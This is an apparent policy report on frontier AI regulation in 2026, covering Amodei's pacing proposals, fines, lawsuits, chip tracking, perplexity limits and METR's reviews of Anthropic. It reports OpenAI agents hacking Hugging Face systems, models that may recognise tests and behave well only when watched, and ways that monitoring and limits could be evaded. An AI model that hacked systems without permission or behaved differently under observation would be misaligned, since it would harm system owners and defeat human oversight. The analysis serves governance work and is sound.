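*Dem lawmaker hopes to add AI containment language to FRONTIER Act* (Kelley, 2026) reports that in August Representative Suhas Subramanyam, a Democratic cosponsor, was pushing for a committee to take up the bill in September and to add rules on containment. Congress had not passed the bill by early December, and it will lapse when the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027. Democrats will then control both houses, and Senate Democrats are preparing a comprehensive AI bill of their own, according to the investor newsletter *AI* (Parekh, 2026). President Trump could veto whatever they pass.

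### Amodei's proposals

Dario Amodei of Anthropic has asked for stronger powers than any of these. Until 2026, his company mostly supported transparency laws such as SB 53. In June, he argued in *Policy on the AI Exponential* that the risks had become clear enough for binding rules like those for aircraft. Under his proposal, outside evaluators would test powerful models for four dangers: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated AI research that could speed up the other three. The government could block a release if the risk was unacceptable. He added that the most powerful systems might one day resemble nuclear material more than aircraft, and would then need stricter rules.

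Anthropic's framework would apply to models trained with more than 10^25 operations by companies with over $500 million in AI revenue or $1 billion in research spending. Quartz reported that fines would depend on a company's global revenue and rise with repeated violations.

The June proposals covered releases. In September, *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) called for developers to slow down, and in November, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) extended his proposals to cover developers' internal work. Developers would assess the risks each time they began to train a frontier model or use it internally. Outside evaluators would have roughly the same access as employees. The government could block training and internal use as well as release, under a defined procedure that prevented arbitrary decisions. Parekh calls this close to a licence to train. Amodei still opposes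 a general pause because he thinks it infeasible and does not want authoritarian states to build advanced AI first.

He also proposed a waiting period, perhaps 60 to 90 days at first, during which a developer could not use a significantly more capable model to help build its successors. An agency could lengthen the wait. The aim is to keep AI systems from improving one another faster than people can check the results.

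A 60-day wait delays the next model by less than 60 days, because the developer's staff keep working with the older model. If the new model would make research s times as fast as the old one does, then in w days of waiting the staff do work that would have taken w/s days with the new model. The delay is therefore w × (1 − 1/s) days.

| Speed with the new model, compared with the old | 14-day wait | 60-day wait | 90-day wait |
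|---|---|---|---|
| 1.2 times | 2 days | 10 days | 15 days |
| 2 times | 7 days | 30 days | 45 days |
| 10 times | 13 days | 54 days | 81 days |

The rule therefore imposes little burden while AI contributes little to research, and takes effect as AI contributes more. In November, METR found that Anthropic's models were improving nearly twice as fast with AI's help as they would have without it. The gain from one model to the next is presumably smaller, so the first row is probably closest to the present.

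Anthropic has adopted a 14-day wait, far shorter than the one Amodei recommends. It has also postponed training its next model from November to January, and says it used the time to fix more than 18,000 security issues. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026) attributes the short wait to pressure from investors and competitors. A developer that waits alone falls behind its rivals, which is a good argument for requiring all developers by law to wait the same length of time.

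Some critics find the plan too weak. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, supports the waiting period and the power to block training, but estimates that a 60 to 90 day wait would delay the full automation of AI research by only about two months. The 14-day version would delay it by about two weeks, and the postponed training run would delay it by two or three days. These are medians from a speculative model, and Lifland stresses their uncertainty. He would rather pause AI research now and negotiate a slowdown with China, because he expects making superhuman AI safe to take many years.

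### Is this regulatory capture?

Others suspect that Amodei wants rules that would protect his company from competition. When he published the June essay, Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* predicted that people would accuse Anthropic of trying to lock in its dominance. Amodei acknowledged in September that his calls for regulation draw this accusation. Axios' *AI leaders beg* (2026) reported that David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called the November plan "regulatory capture". *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* (Terry, 2026) says the proposals have been received coldly outside Anthropic.

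The suspicion has some basis. If testing and embedded evaluators cost each developer $50 million a year, that would be 0.1 percent of revenue for a company with $50 billion in revenue and 10 percent for one with $500 million. Anthropic could also influence the standards, since it knows more about testing frontier models than almost any official does.

Other parts of the plan are hard to explain as self-protection. The thresholds exempt small companies. The power to block training would apply to Anthropic, which has already had one model ordered off the market. Amodei says that compliance should not shield a company from lawsuits, and that states should be free to pass stricter laws in most areas. A company that mainly wanted protection would more likely have asked for a safe harbour and a federal override. The waiting period could narrow Anthropic's lead if the law applied it only to models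 more capable than any already available.

Anthropic's motives do not determine whether the plan would work. A legislature could create a power to block training and still reduce the risk of regulatory capture by having a public body set the standards and choose the evaluators.

### Lawsuits over the break-ins

Two lawsuits arose from the Hugging Face incident, both in San Francisco Superior Court. Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology (LASST), a nonprofit law group, filed the first on 29 September. LASST alleges that about 700 OpenAI agents took part, according to ABC News' *AI safety group sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack* (2026).

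LASST is suing on its own behalf, arguing that it had to divert staff and money to respond to the incident. It wants the court to forbid OpenAI from knowingly accessing other people's computers without permission and from unfair practices that threaten the public with serious harm. OpenAI calls the suit meritless (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI lawsuit asks court to stop its AI agents hacking again*).

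A California law in force since January bars companies from arguing in their defense that their AI caused the harm autonomously (Lotz, 2026, *OpenAI hit with landmark lawsuit following Hugging Face hack*). LASST still has to prove the rest of its case, including that OpenAI acted knowingly. That could be difficult if the company believed its test environment was secure.

Rob Bonta, California's attorney general, filed the second suit on 16 November. He alleges that OpenAI knowingly developed dangerous models without necessary safeguards and misled the public about safety, making the company a public nuisance. He wants a judge to order changes and make OpenAI give up the profits from its risky practices. Such an order could go well beyond the $1 million per violation available under SB 53. OpenAI replied that the state had singled it out over a problem every major AI developer has found, and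 that it had published detailed reports and strengthened its safeguards.

Both suits ask a judge to change how OpenAI develops AI, and compensating a victim is not the main aim of either. They use the courts to prevent harm, though only after a first incident. Florida's attorney general, James Uthmeier, made an even broader request on 28 September, asking a court to stop OpenAI from developing its technology further for now. Judges can issue emergency orders within days when the evidence is strong, but they usually know less about AI than a specialised agency would, and a full trial can take years.

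### Which powers could act before a catastrophe?

The table sorts these powers by what they do and when regulators can first use them. It groups each fine with the duty it enforces, so a penalty for a late incident report falls under monitoring.

| Power | Kind | Earliest point | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU information requests and evaluations | Monitoring | Release; earlier use disputed | In force |
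| EU orders to restrict or withdraw a model | Prevention | Release | In force |
| SB 53 summaries of internal risks | Monitoring | Before release | In force |
| SB 53 incident reports | Monitoring | Mostly after harm | In force |
| RAISE Act incident reports | Monitoring | After an incident | In force from January 2027 |
| White House accord's auditors | Monitoring | Before release | Voluntary |
| Federal national security order | Prevention | After release, in the one case so far | Used in June 2026 |
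| FRONTIER Act verifiers | Monitoring | Before release | Bill |
| FRONTIER Act suspensions | Prevention | During training, if catastrophe is imminent | Bill |
| Power to block training | Prevention | Before training | Amodei's proposal |
| Waiting period | Prevention | Before a model helps build the next one | Amodei's proposal |
| Court orders to change practices | Prevention | Usually after a first incident | Two suits pending |
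| Suits for damages | Liability | After harm | Available |

No AI law in force in the EU or the United States requires a developer to get permission before training a frontier model. The compulsory power that applies earliest in a model's development is California's power under SB 53 to require risk summaries, which only provide information. If a summary described an alarming model, the state could warn the public or ask a court for an order, but SB 53 itself would not let officials stop the work.

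The proposals would close much of this gap, but each depends on someone recognising the danger in time. The FRONTIER Act requires a finding that catastrophe is imminent, and by then a suspension may come too late. Amodei's version could allow earlier action, based on a judgement that a model's safeguards were no longer adequate for its capabilities, provided that evaluators can measure both.

### How do the fines compare with revenue?

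Take a developer with $50 billion in annual revenue, or about $137 million a day. These are the largest fines it could face:

| Law | Largest fine | Share of annual revenue | Time to earn it |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53, per violation | $1 million | 0.002% | 11 minutes |
| RAISE Act, per repeat violation | $3 million | 0.006% | 32 minutes |
| FRONTIER Act, per violation per day | $10 million | 0.02% | 1 hour 45 minutes |
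| EU AI Act | $1.5 billion | 3% | 11 days |

Suppose a developer has a new model that would bring in $10 billion a year and cost half that to run. Skipping 60 days of safety testing would then be worth about $820 million in earlier profit. The EU's maximum fine would deter the company only if it saw a more than 55 percent chance of having to pay. Under SB 53, California's attorney general would have to prove more than 820 separate violations to take away the gain. The proposed federal fine would grow every day, so a company that defied a suspension for the whole 45 days would owe $450 million. Its managers could also face prosecution.

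The state fines work better against smaller breaches. Filing an incident report takes almost no effort, so even a modest chance of losing $1 million, along with the bad publicity, is a good reason to file. The fines do little to get companies to report incidents that might lead a regulator to delay their next model, for the same reason that the laboratory facing closure kept quiet about its filter.

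An order to withdraw a model can cost the developer more than any of these fines. If a fifth of its revenue came from the EU, and running costs again took half, losing that market would cost it about $14 million a day. After 110 days, the loss would exceed the largest fine the Commission could impose. The developer could end the loss by fixing the problem, which gives it a reason to act quickly. But withdrawing the model from sale would leave it running on the developer's own computers.

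## Can AI development be monitored as nuclear material is?

To know what a developer is running on its own computers, a regulator would need something like the accounts, seals and cameras that nuclear inspectors use. In 2023, OpenAI's leaders suggested an international body modelled on the IAEA, and many researchers have examined the idea. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history.

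Most people who discuss an "IAEA for AI" also stress its limits. Software is harder to track than plutonium, and AI changes faster than international institutions do. Private companies lead AI development, whereas governments controlled early nuclear research. Governments also agree less about the danger than they did after Hiroshima. Some researchers are more hopeful. Mauricio Baker argued in 2023 that checking compliance with an AI treaty could be no harder than problems nuclear arms inspectors have already solved, if governments focus on hardware and develop the methods in time. Hatz defends the comparison even where the technologies differ, because learning that a nuclear policy would fail for AI is useful.

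### Chips as the material to count

Specialised chips are the closest thing AI has to plutonium. Developers train their models on thousands of these chips at once, in large data centres. The chips are expensive and very hard to make. Only one company, ASML, makes the machines that print the most advanced ones. Another, TSMC, produces almost all of those chips, and three firms supply the fast memory they need. This makes the supply of chips easier to control than that of uranium, which many countries can mine. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) concludes that inspectors could follow every new chip from the factory to a registered data centre, and that governments could halt production if tracking failed.

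Existing chips are harder to find. There are about 20 million, and public information links 15.7 million to an owner. Koopmanschap and Barten expect roughly a million to remain unaccounted for after further tracing. Chips also emit no radiation, so inspectors can't find them with a detector.

Inspectors could also keep accounts of computing time. Larsen and Dean (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, propose that developers regularly disclose how they divide their computing power, and that an independent auditor check the figures. In their illustration, a developer spends 64 percent on making its models more capable and 19 percent on serving customers. Larsen and Dean would then cap the share spent on making models more capable.

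Accounts of computing time could be more exact than those of a reprocessing plant, which dissolves nuclear fuel, because a computer can log every job. But small errors would still matter. If a developer had a million chips and its accounts were accurate to within 1 percent, the uncertainty the IAEA expects at a reprocessing plant, the unexplained computing time could equal as much as the full output of 10,000 chips. The auditor would also have to decide what each job was for, which could be difficult because the same experiment may make a model both safer and more capable.

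### A significant quantity that keeps shrinking

Lawmakers already use a rough counterpart of the significant quantity, a threshold on the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. SB 53 sets its threshold at 10^26 operations, and the EU AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk above 10^25. A developer can estimate the number before training starts, so a regulator can apply the rule before anyone knows what the model will be able to do.

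Experts dispute how much plutonium a bomb needs, but the physics does not change from year to year. The computing needed for a dangerous AI model can fall over time because, as the research group Epoch AI points out, better software lets developers reach the same capability with less computing. If the amount needed fell by a factor of three each year, a capability that takes 10^26 operations today would take 10^25 in just over two years. To keep covering that capability, a regulator would have to lower the computing threshold tenfold, and the rule would then apply to many more developers.

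A threshold also misses improvements made outside pretraining, the first and traditionally largest stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text. Caputo (2025), in *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier*, warned that AI laws are largely based on the assumption that capability comes from pretraining. Developers were already finding other ways to improve their models, such as letting them reason for longer before answering. A regulator can count the operations used for these too, but needs a rule for which ones to include.

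### How long from training to dangerous use?

Converting plutonium metal into bomb parts takes at least a week, but a trained AI model may need no conversion. If the danger is that people lose control of a model, that loss could begin inside the developer's data centre before training ends.

Regulators therefore have to detect and respond to a violation before the training run ends. If a run takes 30 days and stopping it takes 10, inspectors have 20 days to detect the violation. That is enough time to examine a declared run, but little time to find a secret one.

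Somebody who steals a finished model doesn't need to train it. A model consists of its weights, the numbers set during training. A trillion weights take up about a terabyte if each needs one byte, and a thief with a 10-gigabit-per-second connection could copy them in about 13 minutes. Running the copy takes far fewer chips than training did. Nvidia's H100, the chip that researchers use as a yardstick, has 80 gigabytes of memory, so 13 of them could hold the model.

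Nuclear accounting looks for missing material, so it can't detect the theft of model weights, because a thief who copies a file leaves the original in place. Hatz notes that the release of model weights has no direct nuclear parallel and could undermine controls on hardware. A government can sometimes recover stolen plutonium, but nobody can recover a file that thousands of people have downloaded. Monitoring after the release would be too late, so regulators would have to protect the weights of a dangerous model before anyone copied them.

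### Seals and cameras for a data centre

Seals work for a container that nobody should open, but a data centre is in constant use, so inspectors need to know what its chips are doing. Researchers have proposed tamper-proof cameras, meters that record power use and network traffic, and security features built into the chips. If inspectors still have doubts, they can have the chips switched off and check that the chips stay off. Koopmanschap and Barten regard this as a reliable last resort because an operator can cut the power to a whole building from one place.

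Inspectors could also repeat part of a training run to see whether it produces the model the developer declared. If a developer divides its records into 1,000 segments and 50 of them hide forbidden work, inspectors who repeat 45 random segments have a 90 percent chance of catching at least one of those 50, by the sampling formula used for nuclear stores. Spot checks work better here than in the search for a single stolen vial, because training a powerful model takes so much computing that a developer would have to falsify many records. The inspectors would need 4.5 percent of the original computing power, as well as access to code and data that the developer guards closely.

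Even a perfect check of the training records would not establish whether the model was safe. A nuclear inspector can infer something about a country's intentions from how far it has enriched its uranium, but an AI inspector has no comparable measurement. A model that finds flaws in a hospital's software could help the hospital repair them or help a criminal exploit them, and its training records would be the same in either case.

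### Finding a hidden data centre

These checks apply only to data centres that inspectors know about. Koopmanschap and Barten of the Existential Risk Observatory compared eight proposals for international AI agreements and divided enforcement into three tasks for governments: preventing anyone from acquiring new chips outside the system, detecting existing undeclared chips, and preventing escape from the control regime, meaning forbidden work on monitored chips. They found that the proposals concentrate on preventing escape and pay less attention to the other two tasks.

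They then asked how well each policy would work as the computing needed for a dangerous model fell. They call the threshold at which a policy stops solving its part of the problem the "enforcement breaking point."

Satellite surveillance could identify large data centres by their cooling equipment. A data centre with the computing power of 10,000 H100s draws about 10 megawatts and has to remove as much heat. It would fit in a building of about 2,000 square metres, but would need large cooling equipment, often a row of cooling towers. Only 3 percent of American commercial buildings of up to about 18,500 square metres have a cooling tower, so a building this small with so much cooling equipment stands out in satellite images.

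Satellite images become unreliable for identifying data centres below roughly 10,000 H100s. One researcher's automated classifier identified every data centre above 10 megawatts in its sample, but missed all four smaller ones. A data centre with 1,000 H100s can use the same air-cooled chillers as hospitals, hotels and supermarkets, and one with 100 fits in a 12-metre container with ordinary air-conditioning units. Electricity records don't help much below roughly 10,000 H100s either, because millions of ordinary businesses use as much power as a data centre with 100 chips.

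A legal threshold usually counts total operations, so a small data centre can reach it by running for longer. An H100 can perform about 10^15 operations a second. If training achieves 40 percent of that, hidden data centres would reach different thresholds in these times:

| Size of hidden data centre | 10^24 operations | 10^25 | 10^26 | 10^27 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 H100s | 289 days | 8 years | 79 years | 790 years |
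| 1,000 H100s | 29 days | 289 days | 8 years | 79 years |
| 10,000 H100s | 3 days | 29 days | 289 days | 8 years |
| 100,000 H100s | 7 hours | 3 days | 29 days | 289 days |

Four of the eight proposals would prohibit outright any training above a set number of operations. Two set the limit at 10^27, one at 10^25 and one at 10^24. A lower limit covers more of the dangerous models but is harder to enforce. Satellites could probably help to enforce the 10^27 limit, because a data centre small enough to escape detection by them would need about eight years to reach it. They could not enforce the 10^24 limit, because a data centre with 1,000 H100s could reach it in a month.

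The proposal with the 10^24 limit also prohibits more than 10^23 operations of further training on an existing model. A container with 100 H100s could perform that many operations in 29 days. Anyone with the weights of a powerful model could therefore break this rule inside a container that looks like any other.

These estimates assume that nobody is trying to hide a data centre. A government could put one underground or beside a factory that already uses a lot of power. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that even concealed sites with 10,000 to 100,000 H100s can't be ruled out, though hiding one at the upper end of that range would be difficult. Whistleblowers, sales records or spies might reveal some of these sites. If somebody gathered a million untraced chips in one place, and they were as fast as the H100, they could perform 10^27 operations in 29 days.

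The figure of 10,000 for satellites rests on one public analysis, and intelligence agencies may be able to find smaller sites. The work leaves out consumer graphics chips and how the United States and China would check each other. It also does not cover what governments should do once they detect a violation, which is where the response to North Korea failed.

If algorithms keep improving, a country could one day build a dangerous model with chips it bought years earlier for another purpose. Nuclear agreements have a similar weakness because a country could build a secret enrichment plant, but that plant would need uranium and specialised centrifuges. Tracking new chips now would at least limit how many are unaccounted for later.

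### Is there a better number than computing power?

Hidden data centres are a smaller problem for a national regulator that supervises a few well-known companies. It mainly needs to know how capable their models are becoming. In *Perplexity and Intelligence* (November 2026), Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, proposed a measure that depends on the model itself rather than on the computing that went into it.

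Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text it did not see in training, and a lower score is better. Models read text in tokens, which are words or parts of words, and assign a probability to each possible next token. The loss is the average of −ln(p), where p is the probability the model gave to the token that came next, and perplexity is e raised to the power of the loss. If a model gives the right tokens probabilities of 1/2 and 1/8, the loss is 1.39 and the perplexity is 4, the same as if it had chosen among four equally likely tokens each time.

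OpenAI measures a model's loss on the company's unpublished code. KIberblick's German article *OpenAI will KI-Tempo an der Perplexity messen* (2026) gives a loss of about 0.99 for GPT-3.5, the basis of the first ChatGPT. The Rupture Brief's *OpenAI's Chief Scientist Wants Rival Labs to Agree on a Stopping Point* (2026) reports that models began to solve open mathematical problems once the loss reached about 0.76. These losses correspond to perplexities of 2.7 and 2.1. A small change in the score can therefore accompany a large change in what a model can do.

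Pachocki wants developers to agree on common limits, based on perplexity and other measurements. They would commit not to cross each limit until they met a specific milestone for understanding and monitoring AI behaviour. Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, who also lead OpenAI, backed limits of this kind on 30 November. Neither essay named an outside body to check the measurements.

This measure has an advantage over a training threshold because it reflects better algorithms as well as more computing power. A METR researcher quoted in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) preferred it to computing power alone for this reason.

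Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). He published Anthropic's own losses and offered to work on shared measures, but argued that perplexity misses much of what makes models capable. Perplexity covers only pretraining. Developers then use reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good results, to teach it to solve problems and write code. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, points out that OpenAI's GPT-4o and its later model o3 had roughly the same loss but scored 127 and 149 on an index of capabilities.

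OpenAI's history supports Kaplan's objection. Mowshowitz observes that pretraining scores hardly changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which were released almost three years apart. A limit set just below GPT-4's loss would have allowed most of the progress of those years. Pretraining has improved quickly since then, so a limit would restrain developers more now. Ivanov's *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve* estimates the effect using models whose weights anyone can download. Among models with the same perplexity, capability rose 52 percent as fast as it did at the open-weight frontier. If the leading companies' models behaved the same way, a year's progress would take at most about 1.9 years under a limit. Ivanov is unsure that they would, and developers under a limit would put more effort into other methods.

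Kaplan fears exactly that response. A cap on pretraining would push developers towards more reinforcement learning, which he thinks may be more dangerous.

Developers could also game a perplexity limit. *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (Larsen, Lifland and Westover, 2026) describes a model that never uses the letter Z. It could be extremely capable, but its perplexity would be infinite because it would give zero probability to any text containing a Z. A developer could do something subtler by training its model to give a probability of one in a million to a dispensable symbol that makes up one token in 100. A model with a true loss of 0.76 would then score about 0.89, close to GPT-4o's 0.90, without becoming noticeably less useful. An auditor who examined the loss token by token would probably catch this, but would need access to the model and the test data.

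Even honestly reported scores are hard to compare, because each company tests on its own code and divides text into tokens differently. If one model splits a passage into 1,000 tokens with an average loss of 0.8 per token, another that predicts the passage equally well but splits it into 500 tokens will have an average loss of 1.6. A shared test, scored per character instead of per token, would remove both differences. Larsen and colleagues think a third party could produce one fairly easily.

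They still support a perplexity limit, as long as a reasonable third party judges compliance, because it would slow progress and developers could improve the standard later. They worry more that companies would keep discovering better training methods while the limit was in force. A company that then broke the limit, or a thief who stole the methods, could catch up very quickly. A country that kept developing centrifuges under a limit on enriched uranium would have the same advantage when it left the agreement.

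### What could METR establish about Anthropic?

A regulator cannot judge from any single number whether a model is dangerous, so somebody has to examine the developer's evidence as a whole. METR's reviews of Anthropic are the best available test of what outsiders can learn this way. Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026) argued, among other things, that its models were unlikely to have strong hidden capabilities and that the expected harm from known misalignment (a model pursuing aims its developer did not intend) was low.

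Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assessed that argument for METR in October, in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. They relied entirely on Anthropic's internal version of the report and called their review "relatively lightweight". Anthropic could have vetoed publication or redacted any part of the review but did neither, and METR made only minor changes in response to the company's comments.

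The reviewers' best guess was that Anthropic was right that the risk of catastrophe was low, but mainly because the models were not yet capable enough, rather than because of Anthropic's safeguards or alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. Some examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public version suggested that Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than outsiders would have thought.

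A finding that AI is safe because its capabilities are limited becomes weaker with each new model. Nuclear inspectors would be in a similar position if they could say only that a country did not yet have enough plutonium for a bomb.

Anthropic's report acknowledges that its models may recognise tests more often than the company believes. A model that behaves well only during tests could pass all of them. Nuclear inspectors do not have this problem, because plutonium weighs the same whether or not they are measuring it.

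More access helped but did not remove the doubt. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published in November, drew on extensive private data. METR again agreed that the risk was low, but found it plausible that Anthropic's models in mid-July had already crossed the company's early warning threshold for automating AI research. The public could not fully check the reasoning. In a companion study, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying it could help competitors. METR added that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations.

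An earlier review had a similar result. In May, METR (2026) agreed with Anthropic that the company's models posed very little risk of causing a catastrophe by automating research, but found Anthropic's evidence inadequate. Anthropic had relied partly on a small staff survey and counted a missing answer as a "no". METR accepted the conclusion largely because of other evidence, including its own tests. Outside reviewers can therefore find mistakes and weak arguments even when they can't rule out the danger.

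Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, doubts that METR can act as a check on the company at all, because it has too few staff and close social ties to AI companies, and Anthropic can revoke whatever authority it has. METR had disclosed the ties itself, and its willingness to publish criticism that Anthropic could have vetoed counts in its favour. The objection about authority is harder to answer, because a developer that invites evaluators in can later withdraw the invitation. When Amodei promised in September to let evaluators work inside Anthropic, he compared them to the supervisors whom regulators place inside banks, but banks cannot send those supervisors away.
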